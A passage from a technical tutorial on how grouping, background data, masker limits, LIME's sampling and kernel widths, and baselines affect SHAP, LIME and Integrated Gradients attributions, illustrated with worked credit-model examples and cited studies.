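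Grouping also solves a ranking problem caused by conditional replacement. Miroshnikov and colleagues point out that when many features carry the same information, each gets such a small share of the credit that it looks unimportant. If ten copies of a feature share a credit of 1/2, each gets 1/20 and ranks below an independent feature with 1/10, although the information they carry matters five times as much.

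Miroshnikov and colleagues group features by building a tree from their measure of dependence and cutting it at a chosen height. A higher cut gives fewer, larger groups that depend less on each other, with more stable but less detailed credits. Putting every feature in one group would make the credit perfectly stable, but it wouldn't show which features mattered.

Grouping features can also make an explanation harder to fool. Fulop repeated a known attack using data about criminal defendants in Florida. The model based its predictions for real defendants only on race, but switched to harmless behaviour when an input looked artificial. KernelSHAP missed the reliance on race, while PartitionExplainer and a hierarchy that Fulop designed by hand both detected it. This is probably because keeping related features together produces fewer artificial-looking inputs. Fulop tested no other attacks.

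### What groups can hide

A group's total can hide members that offset each other. If a lender groups the number of late payments with the credit score, a protective factor, the group gets 0 and the amount owed gets 1. The Owen values inside the group are 1/2 and −1/2, but someone who sees only the totals would conclude that neither member mattered. Publishing the members' credits along with the total prevents this mistake, though those credits may be less stable than the total.

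An analyst who chooses groups to suit a conclusion is harder to guard against. A lender can group the two past-due measures to report that the credit score played no part, or group the score with either measure to report that a good score counted in the borrower's favour. Both reports would be complete and correctly computed, and both groupings would be plausible, because the past-due measures describe the same debts and the credit score reflects late payments.

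*Dimensions of Power* advises against directly comparing scores from different groupings, because changing the groups changes the cooperative game used to compute the scores. In its example of a model that diagnoses disease from symptoms, Shapley and Owen values rank the symptoms differently. It recommends asking, before choosing a method, whether another method would change the top-ranked feature.

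An analyst can check groups the same way, by fixing them before computing any attributions, publishing them with the results, and repeating the calculation with other reasonable groupings. In all four rows of the credit model's table of Owen values, both past-due measures raised the predicted risk and the protective factor didn't. The rows differ on whether the protective factor had any effect and on which past-due measure counted for more, so a lender shouldn't report either as a finding about the model.

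## Background data and custom resampling in SHAP

After grouping the features, a SHAP user still has to choose the background data that SHAP compares the explained input with. For the same model, a missed payment can get a positive attribution when a lender compares an applicant with all its borrowers, and a negative one when the background contains many defaulters.

### The comparison behind a SHAP value

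In a linear model with marginal replacement, adding a feature swaps its background average for the applicant's own value, whichever other features are present. The feature's attribution is therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − mean of feature i in the background data),

where wᵢ is its weight in the model.

Suppose a model adds 2 points of risk for each missed payment, and an applicant has missed one. Five percent of the lender's borrowers default. Defaulters have missed an average of 2.1 payments and the others 0.1, so the overall average is 0.2.

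| Background data | Average missed payments | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 0.2 | 2 × (1 − 0.2) = +1.6 |
| Half defaulters, half others | 1.1 | 2 × (1 − 1.1) = −0.2 |
| Only borrowers who repaid | 0.1 | 2 × (1 − 0.1) = +1.8 |
| Only defaulters | 2.1 | 2 × (1 − 2.1) = −2.2 |

All four attributions are correct. The applicant has missed more payments than the average borrower but slightly fewer than the average in the rebalanced sample. The model adds 2 points for every missed payment, so the −0.2 does not mean that the missed payment lowered the risk score.

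The attributions in the first two rows are averages of those in the last two, weighted by the share of each class: 0.95 × 1.8 − 0.05 × 2.2 = 1.6. This also works for nonlinear models because, as *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) explains, the Shapley values for a set of background rows are the average of the values for each row on its own. An analyst can therefore compute attributions against each class once and combine them for any class balance.

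For the credit model and the input (2, 2, 2), the four kinds of borrower introduced earlier give these attributions when each is the only background row:

| Background row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows contribute nothing because the model already predicts default for those borrowers, with or without the protective factor. Raising their share from 5% to 50% therefore roughly halves every attribution without changing its sign. So rebalancing can reverse an attribution in one model and only shrink it in another. Restricting the background to a cohort, such as borrowers who have the protective factor and no past-due debt, changes the protective factor's attribution from −1/3 to 0.

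### Matching the rows to the question

Hentschel argues that the question should determine the background, and that analysts often choose a random subsample or a set of cluster centres for convenience instead. A lender might need several backgrounds:

| Question | Background data |
|---|---|
| Why is this applicant's risk above average? | A representative sample of all borrowers |
| Why did this applicant miss the cut-off? | Applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off |
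| Why is this applicant riskier than others with the same kind of loan? | Borrowers with that kind of loan |

The TrustyAI software can build such backgrounds by drawing random rows, computing cluster centres, or generating artificial rows for which the model gives an output the user has specified.

Hentschel proposes using real rows whose predictions are close to the model's average prediction as background data. The method takes a fixed number of rows with neighbouring predictions and shifts this window until their mean prediction is as close as possible to the overall average. It involves no random sampling, so it selects the same rows each time. It works less well when few predictions are near the average. The credit model has none there, because every borrower's output is close to 0 or 1. Hentschel acknowledges that the method doesn't prevent unrealistic inputs.

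A user may want some rows to count more than others, for example to undo an earlier rebalancing. Hentschel says that standard SHAP implementations weight all background rows equally, so the user has to repeat rows to simulate weights. To restore a 5% default rate in a table of 500 defaulters and 500 non-defaulters, each non-defaulter must appear 19 times. The table then has 10,000 rows, and the calculation takes much longer. Combining two separate sets of attributions, as above, gives the same answer with the original 1,000 rows.

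### Rebalancing the training data

Defaults, frauds and deaths are rare, and a model trained on few examples of them may predict them badly, so analysts often rebalance the training data. Undersampling discards common cases, while oversampling repeats rare cases or creates artificial ones. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating artificial cases, places each new case between a rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours.

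Rebalancing the training data changes the model, and using the same rebalanced table as background data also changes the baseline that SHAP compares predictions with.

The two effects can be separated in an ideal case. If a model learns the odds of default accurately, randomly repeating or discarding cases by class multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Going from 5% defaulters to 50% multiplies the odds by 19, which adds about 2.9 to every logit. This constant cancels out of the differences that make up a Shapley value, so attributions for the logit don't change if the background stays the same. Attributions for the probability do change, because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

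SMOTE doesn't fit this ideal case because it changes which feature values occur among the rare cases as well as how common those cases are, as Liu (2026) points out in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*. Liu trained one gradient-boosted model on a credit dataset of 1,000 people, 30% of them bad risks, and another on the same data balanced with SMOTE. The two models' rankings of features by average absolute SHAP value had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical.

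This is reassuring for that dataset, but average absolute values can't show whether individual applicants' attributions changed sign. Liu also used path-dependent TreeSHAP, whose rule for absent features depends on the training data. SMOTE alters those data, so the test changed both the model and how absent features were handled.

Other experiments have found larger effects. In *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added 3% random noise to the numerical features of 100 test cases and measured how much their SHAP values changed. Their score is 1 if the values don't change, and it gives more weight to the features with the largest attributions. They tested four kinds of tree model with and without SMOTE.

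| Model | German credit: original | German credit: SMOTE | Staff departures: original | Staff departures: SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.973 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.772 |
| XGBoost | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.905 | 0.936 | 0.700 |
| CatBoost | 0.969 | 0.956 | 0.961 | 0.867 |

SMOTE again made little difference on the credit data, which Liu's test also used. On the staff data, where only 16% of employees had left, SMOTE made all four models better at identifying the people who left but made their explanations less stable. Liu may therefore have found little difference because the credit data had little imbalance to correct.

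*K-IPO* (Tyrovolas, Sofotasios and colleagues, 2026) examines whether adding artificial cases changes how strongly each feature is associated with the outcome. It ranks features before and after oversampling, using a simple statistic of how far apart the two classes are. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the ranking after SMOTE, an oversampling method, had an agreement of 0.86 with the original on data about abalone, a shellfish, but 0.33 on another dataset. The paper's own method accepts artificial cases only if they preserve the original ranking, so its high agreement scores are largely guaranteed. These scores also don't measure agreement between SHAP rankings.

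Leaving the data imbalanced doesn't solve the problem either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment with 30 models on artificial data with two groups of five correlated features. With balanced classes, the order of importance was unstable across models for 7 of the 20 pairs of features within groups. With one rare case for every five common ones, it was unstable for all 20 pairs.

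### Rebalancing the background data

In *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 21 measurements from intensive-care patients, 8.8% of whom died. They computed SHAP values with two backgrounds, one with the original death rate and one with 50% deaths. Using the same model for both isolates the effect of the background data.

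The most and least important measurements kept roughly the same rank, but heart rate, blood pressure and lactate rose, while creatinine, temperature and haemoglobin fell. The researchers had marked 14 "abnormal points" on the original plot, where a patient's attribution for a measurement didn't fit the general trend. With the balanced background, 11 of these no longer stood out.

Liu and colleagues conclude that imbalance had made the original values inaccurate. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the two backgrounds give different comparisons. One compares a patient with a typical intensive-care patient, and the other with a mixture of patients in which half died. A patient can also depart from the trend because the model combines several measurements, and the departure then describes the model correctly.

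They also balanced the set of patients whose predictions they explained, and two of the three remaining abnormal points disappeared. Undersampling probably removed those two patients, because with a fixed background, a patient's SHAP values don't depend on which other patients are on the plot. Balancing the explained cases can also change a ranking of average importance without changing any patient's attributions.

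The researchers also trained new models using only the top-ranked measurements. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. With three measurements, the AUC was 0.747 using the balanced ranking and 0.733 using the original. With nine or more, the difference was below 0.01. Balancing may help slightly in choosing a few predictors, but that doesn't make a balanced background the right one for explaining one patient's risk.

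### The 100-row limit

SHAP may discard most of a carefully chosen background dataset. It replaces absent features using objects called maskers. According to SHAP's documentation, the Independent masker keeps at most 100 background rows by default, randomly sampling any larger table, and the Partition masker has the same limit. The sampling function uses a fixed random seed by default, so rerunning the code selects the same rows and doesn't show how much the results depend on them.

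In GitHub pull request 3650, *improve transparency concerning background samples* (May 2024), the maintainer CloseChoice proposed a visible warning when SHAP samples the background data. The proposal answered issue 3461, an earlier request for more transparency. A reviewer objected that sampling happens in most runs, so a warning each time would annoy people. CloseChoice replied that it was bad practice to sample without at least informing the user.

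A user then reported that TreeExplainer always cut the background to 100 rows, whatever they tried. CloseChoice said that it shouldn't, and suggested passing a masker with a higher limit. The user replied that this hadn't worked and opened issue 3680. The code the user quoted explains the confusion. TreeExplainer puts a plain table into an Independent masker, which applies the default limit before TreeExplainer reads the data. But it also accepts an Independent masker that the user has already built, so this call keeps up to 1,000 rows:

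```python
background = shap.maskers.Independent(X, max_samples=1000)
explainer = shap.TreeExplainer(model, background)
```

SHAP 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, added a message when SHAP samples the background data, but the release notes list no change to the limit. Python hides messages at the "information" level by default, so most users will still not see this one.

| Explainer | What happens to a plain table with more than 100 rows |
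|---|---|
| PermutationExplainer, ExactExplainer, PartitionExplainer | The masker keeps 100 rows unless the user raises the limit |
| TreeExplainer | Keeps 100 rows, unless the user passes an Independent masker with a higher limit |
| KernelExplainer, SamplingExplainer | Use every row |
| DeepExplainer | Uses every row |

TreeExplainer's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows for marginal replacement, but TreeExplainer uses at most 100 if the user passes a plain table. Without a background table, it uses the path-dependent rule, so the limit doesn't apply. For large backgrounds, SHAP recommends SamplingExplainer over KernelExplainer.

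The limit matters most for rare features. If 1% of borrowers have been bankrupt, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. Anyone who hasn't been bankrupt then gets an attribution of exactly zero for bankruptcy, because every replacement value is the same as their own. In a linear model, this error is only 1% of the feature's weight per person, but it applies to 99% of people, so bankruptcy's average absolute attribution falls to about half its proper value. There is also a 6% chance that the sample contains three bankrupt borrowers, which makes the average about twice what it should be. A sample of 1,000 has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing no bankrupt borrowers.

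### How much the sample size matters

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured how much explanations vary when the background is chosen at random. They used DeepExplainer on a neural network that predicted deaths in the same intensive-care database. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 random backgrounds and explained the same 13,476 cases with each one.

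Going from 100 to 1,000 rows reduced the variance of the SHAP values by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the measurement. For age, the total variance across cases fell from 153 to 11. This is close to what sampling theory predicts, since the variance of an average falls tenfold when the sample is ten times as large.

The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and compared them across backgrounds.

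| Agreement between rankings (1 = identical) | 100 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Same measurements in each quarter | 0.868 | 0.924 |
| Same neighbours in the same order, average | 0.432 | 0.644 |
| Same neighbours in the same order, second quarter | 0.269 | 0.476 |

A user could therefore trust SHAP to separate the more important measurements from the less important ones, but not to give their exact order, even with 1,000 rows. The middle of the ranking was the least stable because its measurements had similar importance, so small errors could swap them. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) describes the same pattern across different models of credit-card default in Taiwan, where the strongest and weakest variables had more stable ranks than those in between.

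Yuan and colleagues recommend using as many background rows as is practical. Their results come from one dataset and one network, so they don't establish how many rows are enough for other models. Users can test a background size directly by repeating the calculation with several random backgrounds of that size and reporting how much the attributions vary.

### KernelSHAP's second source of randomness

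KernelSHAP's results can vary between runs even with a fixed background, because it usually evaluates only a random sample of the masks. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) ran it 20 times on the same case with 16 features and 200 masks, and took the four most relevant features each time. The overlap between these sets was 0.74, where 1 means every run selected the same four.

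Kelodjou and colleagues trace the instability to how KernelSHAP chooses masks. KernelSHAP starts with masks that keep or remove a single feature, then uses those that keep or remove two, and so on, in sets they call layers. At some point it stops completing layers and draws the rest of its masks at random from all those that remain. Their example has 15 features and a budget of 1,200 masks.

| Layer | Masks in the layer | Used by KernelSHAP | Used by ST-SHAP |
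|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| 3 | 910 | 960 drawn at random from layers 3 to 7 | 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | | 50 drawn at random |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | | 0 |

Their alternative, ST-SHAP, uses every mask in each layer that fits within the budget and samples at random only from the next layer. If the budget exactly covers a whole number of layers, such as 30 or 240 masks here, it uses no random masks and every run gives the same answer. In tests on eight datasets, with ten cases each and 20 runs per case, the runs for each case agreed perfectly at those budgets.

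Repeatable attributions can still be wrong. Kelodjou and colleagues compared attributions from layer 1 alone with exact SHAP values. For Boston house prices, the two were almost the same. For a random forest that predicted credit-card defaults, the layer-1 attributions were barely more accurate than giving every feature the same attribution. Layer 1 leaves out the model's output when about half the features are present, which can matter a great deal when features interact strongly.

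KernelSHAP runs the model on every background row for every mask, so in a fixed amount of computing time, using more masks means using fewer rows. With 16 features, 2,080 masks (2,048 plus two per feature) and 100 rows require 208,000 model outputs for a single prediction, and 1,000 rows require about 2 million. To find out which source of error is larger, a user can repeat the calculation with the background fixed, then again with a new random background each time. If the SHAP values vary about as much in both cases, most of the variation comes from the masks, and extra background rows won't help much.

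### Writing a custom masker

A user who needs a different rule for replacing features can write a masker. In its simplest form, this is a function that receives a mask and the explained input and returns one or more complete inputs. SHAP runs the model on these inputs and averages the outputs to get v(S). The following masker compares each applicant only with past borrowers who had the same loan product:

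```python
def same_product(mask, x):
    rows = history[history[:, PRODUCT] == x[PRODUCT]]
    return np.where(mask, x, rows)

explainer = shap.PermutationExplainer(model.predict, same_product)
```

Here `history` is a numerical array of past borrowers and `PRODUCT` is the position of the product column. Where the mask is true, `np.where` keeps the applicant's value, and elsewhere it takes the values from the matching rows. The product always gets an attribution of zero because the applicant and the matching rows all have the same one. The reference output differs between products, so the lender shouldn't compare the attributions of applicants with different products as if they were measured from the same reference.

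A custom masker has to meet several requirements for its attributions to be valid:

- **Keeping everything:** when the mask keeps every feature, the masker must return the explained input unchanged. Otherwise the attributions add up to the wrong total.
- **Removing everything:** when the mask removes every feature, the returned rows must represent the intended comparison. Values from the explained input should remain only if the comparison depends on them, as the product does here.
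- **Repeatability:** the same mask and input must always give the same rows. A masker that draws new rows on each call adds noise to every difference between two outputs.
- **Related columns:** if one column is calculated from others, such as the ratio of debt to income, the masker should recalculate it or replace all the columns together. Otherwise it creates applicants whose figures contradict each other.

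SHAP's maskers can also have optional features that save time. One, the `invariants` method, identifies where the applicant's values already match the background, so SHAP can avoid running the model again. Tessl's summary of the programming interface lists another, a setting for maskers that can update a previous mask instead of starting again. An error in either can produce wrong attributions without stopping the program, so a first version should leave them out.

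TreeExplainer accepts only the Independent masker and raises an error for any other, including a custom one. A lender that wants custom resampling for a tree model has to use a slower general-purpose explainer or, for comparisons based on a category such as loan product, create a separate Independent masker for each group of borrowers.

### What the additivity check can't detect

SHAP's additivity check helps find calculation errors by testing whether the attributions satisfy completeness. Alibi's documentation reports that the values from SHAP's tree method failed to add up for some people in a census dataset. A failure can also come from the check itself. SHAP 0.47.1, released in March 2025, fixed a numerical overflow that made the check fail, as well as tolerances that were too tight.

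Passing the completeness check doesn't show that the background suits the question, because completeness holds for any background. In the missed-payments example, attributions of +1.6 and −0.2 both pass, and so would −1,998 from a background in which everyone had missed 1,000 payments. The check also can't detect the 100-row limit, because SHAP computes the attributions and the reference output from the same reduced sample. It is even less informative for KernelSHAP, because the regression enforces completeness, so the attributions pass however few masks were used.

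A better test of the background compares the reference output with the model's average output for the population the user has in mind. If 5% of borrowers default and a well-calibrated model has a reference output of 50%, the background is probably a rebalanced sample. This test can also miss problems because, as Hentschel notes, two backgrounds with the same average prediction can give different attributions.

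The credit model could be explained using a background of (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), or one of (0, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 0). Both backgrounds have a reference output of 1/2 and an average of 1 in every column. For the input (2, 2, 2), the first gives attributions of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6, and the second gives 1/4, 1/4 and 0. The backgrounds differ only in which values occur together, so a user has to inspect the rows as well as the column averages.

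## LIME's samples, segments and weights

SHAP takes its replacement values from rows that the user supplies. LIME's explainer for tables also requires training data, but by default it keeps only summaries of the columns and generates its own rows from them. For images and text, LIME needs only the input and the model. Its default settings therefore determine the groups, replacement values and weights unless the user changes them.

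### Default settings

The settings below come from LIME's documentation and LIME's source code.

| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | The quarter of the training data that a column's value falls in | A segment of adjoining pixels with similar colours | A word, with all its occurrences together |
| When it is absent | The column takes a random value from another quarter | Every pixel takes the segment's average colour | The word disappears throughout the text |
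| Altered inputs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 | 25, with distances multiplied by 100 |

For a numerical column, LIME splits the training data into four bins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. To create a sample, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from a normal distribution fitted to that bin and cut off at its edges. A column counts as present if the value lands in the applicant's bin, so even a "present" feature rarely keeps the applicant's exact value. LIME samples each column separately, so it can generate a borrower with a dozen late payments and no debt. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this removes the correlation even between strongly correlated columns.

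The original LIME paper turned absent image segments grey, but the current code fills each one with its own average colour unless the user specifies another. The code also draws a new random seed for the segmentation on each call unless the user fixes one, so the segments may differ slightly between runs.

### How local the samples are

The LIME library weights a sample at distance D by exp(−D²/(2w²)), where w is the kernel width. A larger w gives distant samples more weight. For tabular data, D² is the number of columns in which the sample falls in a different bin from the applicant.

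These weights make the default neighbourhood very wide. A sample that matches the applicant in no column gets 41% of the weight of one that matches in every column, however many columns there are. With 12 columns, the average sample matches the applicant in only three, and about one in 17 million matches in all 12.

LIME has a similar problem with images. It hides each segment with probability 1/2, so with 50 segments, more than 99% of the samples have between 15 and 35 hidden. The narrower kernel gives more weight to images with fewer hidden segments, but it can't give weight to nearly complete images that LIME never generated.

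If a user turns off the binning of numerical columns, LIME draws values around each column's average in the training data, unless the user sets another option to centre them on the applicant. The project's list of planned improvements includes better alternatives to binning and better ways to sample around a data point, such as conditional sampling.

### What a bin's coefficient means

Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what LIME's coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows. When all samples have equal weight, a column's coefficient converges to the average output for samples in the applicant's bin minus the average output for samples in the other bins. It doesn't measure the effect of one more late payment or one more dollar of debt.

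Suppose a linear model adds one point for each point of a score, and the score is spread evenly from 0 to 100 in the training data. SHAP with marginal replacement gives the score minus its average, 50. LIME's coefficient depends only on the bin:

| Applicant's score | SHAP | LIME, four bins | LIME, five bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | −1 | −16.7 | 0 |
| 51 | +1 | +16.7 | 0 |
| 74 | +24 | +16.7 | +25 |
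| 76 | +26 | +50 | +25 |

With four bins, a score of 51 falls between 50 and 75, where the average is 62.5. The average across the other three bins is 45.8, which is 16.7 lower. Applicants with scores of 51 and 74 get the same coefficient, but an applicant with a score of 49 gets one with the opposite sign. With five bins, a score of 51 falls in the middle bin, whose average equals that of the others, so its coefficient is zero and would still be zero if the model added 1,000 points for each point of the score.

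Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this cancellation with a linear model of ten features. For an input near the middle of every feature's range, changing from four bins to five took all ten of LIME's coefficients to nearly zero. LIME's default of four bins avoids the exact cancellation for evenly spread data, but custom bins can trigger it. For linear models, adjusting the kernel width doesn't change these coefficients.

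The theory also supports LIME in some respects. A feature that the model doesn't use gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. Conditional SHAP values don't guarantee this. If the model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's coefficient depends only on its own effect. For decision trees, however, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the bins can produce misleading artefacts.

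### What a segment's coefficient means

In an image, the coefficient describes the effect of a segment's detail, because the masked version keeps its average colour. For a model that is linear in the pixel values, the coefficient is exactly

Σ (pixel's weight in the model) × (pixel's value − segment's average value),

summed over the pixels in the segment. Integrated Gradients gives the same total if its baseline is the image with every segment filled in.

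A relevant segment can therefore get a coefficient of zero. Suppose a model measures the brightness of a photograph by averaging all its pixels. Replacing a segment with its own average colour leaves that brightness unchanged, so every segment gets zero, even though the model uses every pixel. A patch of uniform blue sky gets zero with any model, because masking it leaves the image unchanged. Filling the segments with black could change the output in both cases, but it would also produce stranger pictures.

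### Merging segments

The number of segments also affects the coefficients. Suppose a model returns 1 if four segments, A, B, C and D, are all visible and 0 otherwise. If all 16 masks have equal weight, A's coefficient is the average output with A visible minus the average with A hidden. Only one of the eight masks that show A gives an output of 1, so the coefficient is 1/8. The coefficients of A, B and C add up to 3/8.

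If the user merges A, B and C into one segment, only four masks remain. The merged segment is visible in two of them, and one of those two gives an output of 1, so its coefficient in the refitted line is 1/2.

| Segments | Each coefficient | Sum of all coefficients | Fitted line's output for the full image | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 0.27 |
| AB, C, D | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.43 |
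| ABC, D | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.67 |

R² is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fitted line reproduces. The model's output for the full image is 1 in every row. In the last row, the coefficients happen to add up to 1, but the line's output for the full image is 3/4 because its intercept is −1/4.

Merging only A and B leaves their total at 1/4. When the weights are equal, merging two segments preserves their total in any model, because their separate coefficients add up to the average effect of showing both segments instead of neither, and the merged coefficient measures the same effect. In the credit model, the past-due measures have LIME coefficients of 1/2 each, and merging them gives 1. But merging can change the other coefficients. The protective factor's coefficient goes from −1/2 to 0 in the credit model, and C's and D's double in the four-segment model.

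Shapley values give each of the four segments 1/4, so merging three of them lowers their total from 3/4 to 1/2, whereas in LIME the same merge raises it from 3/8 to 1/2. An analyst therefore can't assume that merging segments will affect both methods in the same way.

LIME's default image weights change the figures but not the pattern. If we take many samples and ignore LIME's small penalty on large coefficients, each of the four segments gets about 0.28. Three segments total 0.83 separately and 1.00 when merged. Merging a pair changes its total from 0.56 to 0.55, so the equality for pairs is only approximate with these weights.

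### Choosing the kernel width

As the kernel width approaches zero, all of LIME's coefficients for tabular data approach zero, because only samples that match the explained row's bin on every feature keep any weight, leaving nothing to compare them with. As the width grows, the coefficients settle at their equal-weight values. Between these limits, a coefficient can change sign, as Garreau and von Luxburg found when they explained a nonlinear model trained on wine data.

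In an earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed that a poor choice of width can also erase a relevant feature. They used a simplified version of LIME that measures the actual distance between a sample and the explained input. Their model, f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, ignored eight other features. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although the model's two coefficients are equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ was zero, but the one for x₁ was not. Their later work showed that this cannot happen for linear models with LIME's default weights, which count mismatched bins, so the result is a warning about custom distance measures more than about the default.

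*BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian version of LIME, notes that there is no effective procedure for finding the best kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020) describes a trade-off in which a wider kernel makes repeated explanations more alike but makes the line fit the model less well.

Defaults also differ between software packages. The image explainer in DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps LIME but sets the default kernel width to 25 instead of 0.25. With LIME's usual cosine distance, which can't exceed 1 for masks, this gives every sample almost exactly the same weight. deel-ai's Xplique library uses a width of 45 with Euclidean distance and only 150 samples. Two people who report using LIME's defaults on the same image may therefore have fitted quite different regressions.

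For images, LIME measures distance between masks, so hiding a segment that fills half the picture counts the same as hiding one that fills a hundredth of it. visualime's *image segmentation* guide recommends measuring distance between the images themselves when segments differ greatly in size.

### A comparison with SHAP when ages are binned

Binning can also happen before the data reach the explainer. Patel tested how this affects KernelSHAP and LIME, using a random forest that predicts from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000.

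Patel trained the model on exact ages and froze it, then gave it the midpoint of an age band in place of each exact age. He used 3, 5 or 10 bands, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. KernelSHAP and LIME explained the same 120 predictions each time. KernelSHAP used 1,500 masks and 40 background rows, and LIME used 5,000 altered inputs. Patel switched off LIME's own binning, which would otherwise have binned the exact ages too.

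Both tools use random samples, so Patel first measured how much the attribution of age varied between runs on unchanged data. The table shows the typical change caused by binning, divided by this run-to-run variation.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.1 |
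| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's attribution changed by more than its own noise in all six cases, and LIME's in only two. As a share of total attribution, LIME's run-to-run variation was about five times as large as KernelSHAP's, which makes a real change harder to see. LIME's lower count therefore doesn't show that it is more reliable. Binning may still have had an effect where the ratio is below 1, because Patel used the same random samples before and after binning.

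KernelSHAP's changes aren't necessarily errors. Patel proved that binning the ages is equivalent to explaining a person with the rounded age against background data with rounded ages, so KernelSHAP correctly explains a slightly different person. With three bands of equal width, for example, everyone under about 41 is given the age 29.

The predictions hardly changed, however. At most 5.8% of people moved to the other predicted class, and the model's AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. Yet between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the age bands, kept their predicted class while KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by a larger amount than in 95% of its run-to-run changes. Checking that a model is still accurate after its data changes is therefore a poor way to tell whether individual attributions have stayed the same. The feature rankings were much steadier,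 and the typical person's three most important features stayed the same under both tools.

Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages and explained 60 predictions. Age's share of total attribution typically changed by 2.0 percentage points for KernelSHAP and 0.7 for LIME. These changes were about twice as large as those with the frozen model and five bands, but here the model had changed as well as the data.

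Patel offers three explanations for the difference between the tools. KernelSHAP must satisfy completeness, so it distributes any change in the output among the features, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb the change. LIME's linear model may also smooth over the steps between age bands, or noise may hide a real effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only one column of one dataset.

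### Giving unrealistic samples less weight

LIME weights each sample by its distance from the explained input, whether or not the sample looks like real data. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds a score for how much an altered image resembles the training data. A neural network compares the image with the typical features of every class in that data. The image scores 1 if it is at least as close to some class as the original is, 0 if it is no closer than a completely masked image, and in between otherwise. The method multiplies the model's output by this score before calculating the explanation.

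Qiu and colleagues report significant improvements when they add the score to LIME and two other masking methods, both on computed measures and in a study with human participants. However, they also use the score to correct one of the usual measures of quality, so an improvement on that corrected measure isn't independent evidence that the score works.

Multiplying the model's output by a realism score also changes what LIME explains. Suppose a model returns 0.9 whether or not a segment is visible, but hiding the segment lowers the realism score from 1 to 0.5. The adjusted output falls from 0.9 to 0.45, so the segment gets a coefficient of 0.45 even though the model ignores it. Using the score as a regression weight would leave the model's outputs unchanged. But weighting couldn't supply realistic samples if LIME had generated none, and the user would need a second model to judge realism.

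### What LIME promises

Many of these objections rest on a standard that LIME isn't meant to meet, since it is designed only to give a local linear approximation. The software also returns the R² of the fit, the intercept and the linear model's prediction for the explained input. If that prediction is 5/16 and the original model's output is 1, the user can see that the linear model fits badly at that input.

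R² does not always reveal problems with a LIME explanation. In Patel's experiment, the median R² was about 0.545 for exact ages and for every set of age bands, even where LIME's attribution for age had clearly changed. It rose to about 0.62 with LIME's own binning switched on. In the four-segment model, merging segments raises R² from 0.27 to 0.67 without any change to the model, because a linear function can fit the model's outputs more closely when the merged segments are switched on and off together. R² also measures the fit over LIME's own samples, and by default most of these are far from the input being explained.

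A user can test the coefficients more directly by making the change they describe. In an example from the LIME project, a model sorts online messages by whether they are about Christianity or atheism, with 92.4% accuracy. For one message, LIME showed that the model relied on words from the email header, such as "Host" and "NNTP", which have nothing to do with religion. Their coefficients were 0.14 and 0.12, and deleting both words lowered the predicted probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31, as expected from the coefficients. The same test reveals the poor fit in the four-segment model. With a coefficient of 1/8, hiding a segment should lower the output by 1/8, but the output falls from 1 to 0.

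## Baselines and masks in Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give a single feature zero attribution if it has the same value in the baseline as in the input being explained, however much the model relies on it. LIME similarly gives no credit to an image patch of uniform colour, because filling the patch with its own average colour changes nothing.

### Why matching the baseline means zero credit

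Integrated Gradients multiplies a feature's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between its actual value and its baseline value. DeepLIFT multiplies the same difference by a ratio that it calculates from the network. Both methods therefore give a feature zero attribution when its value equals its baseline.

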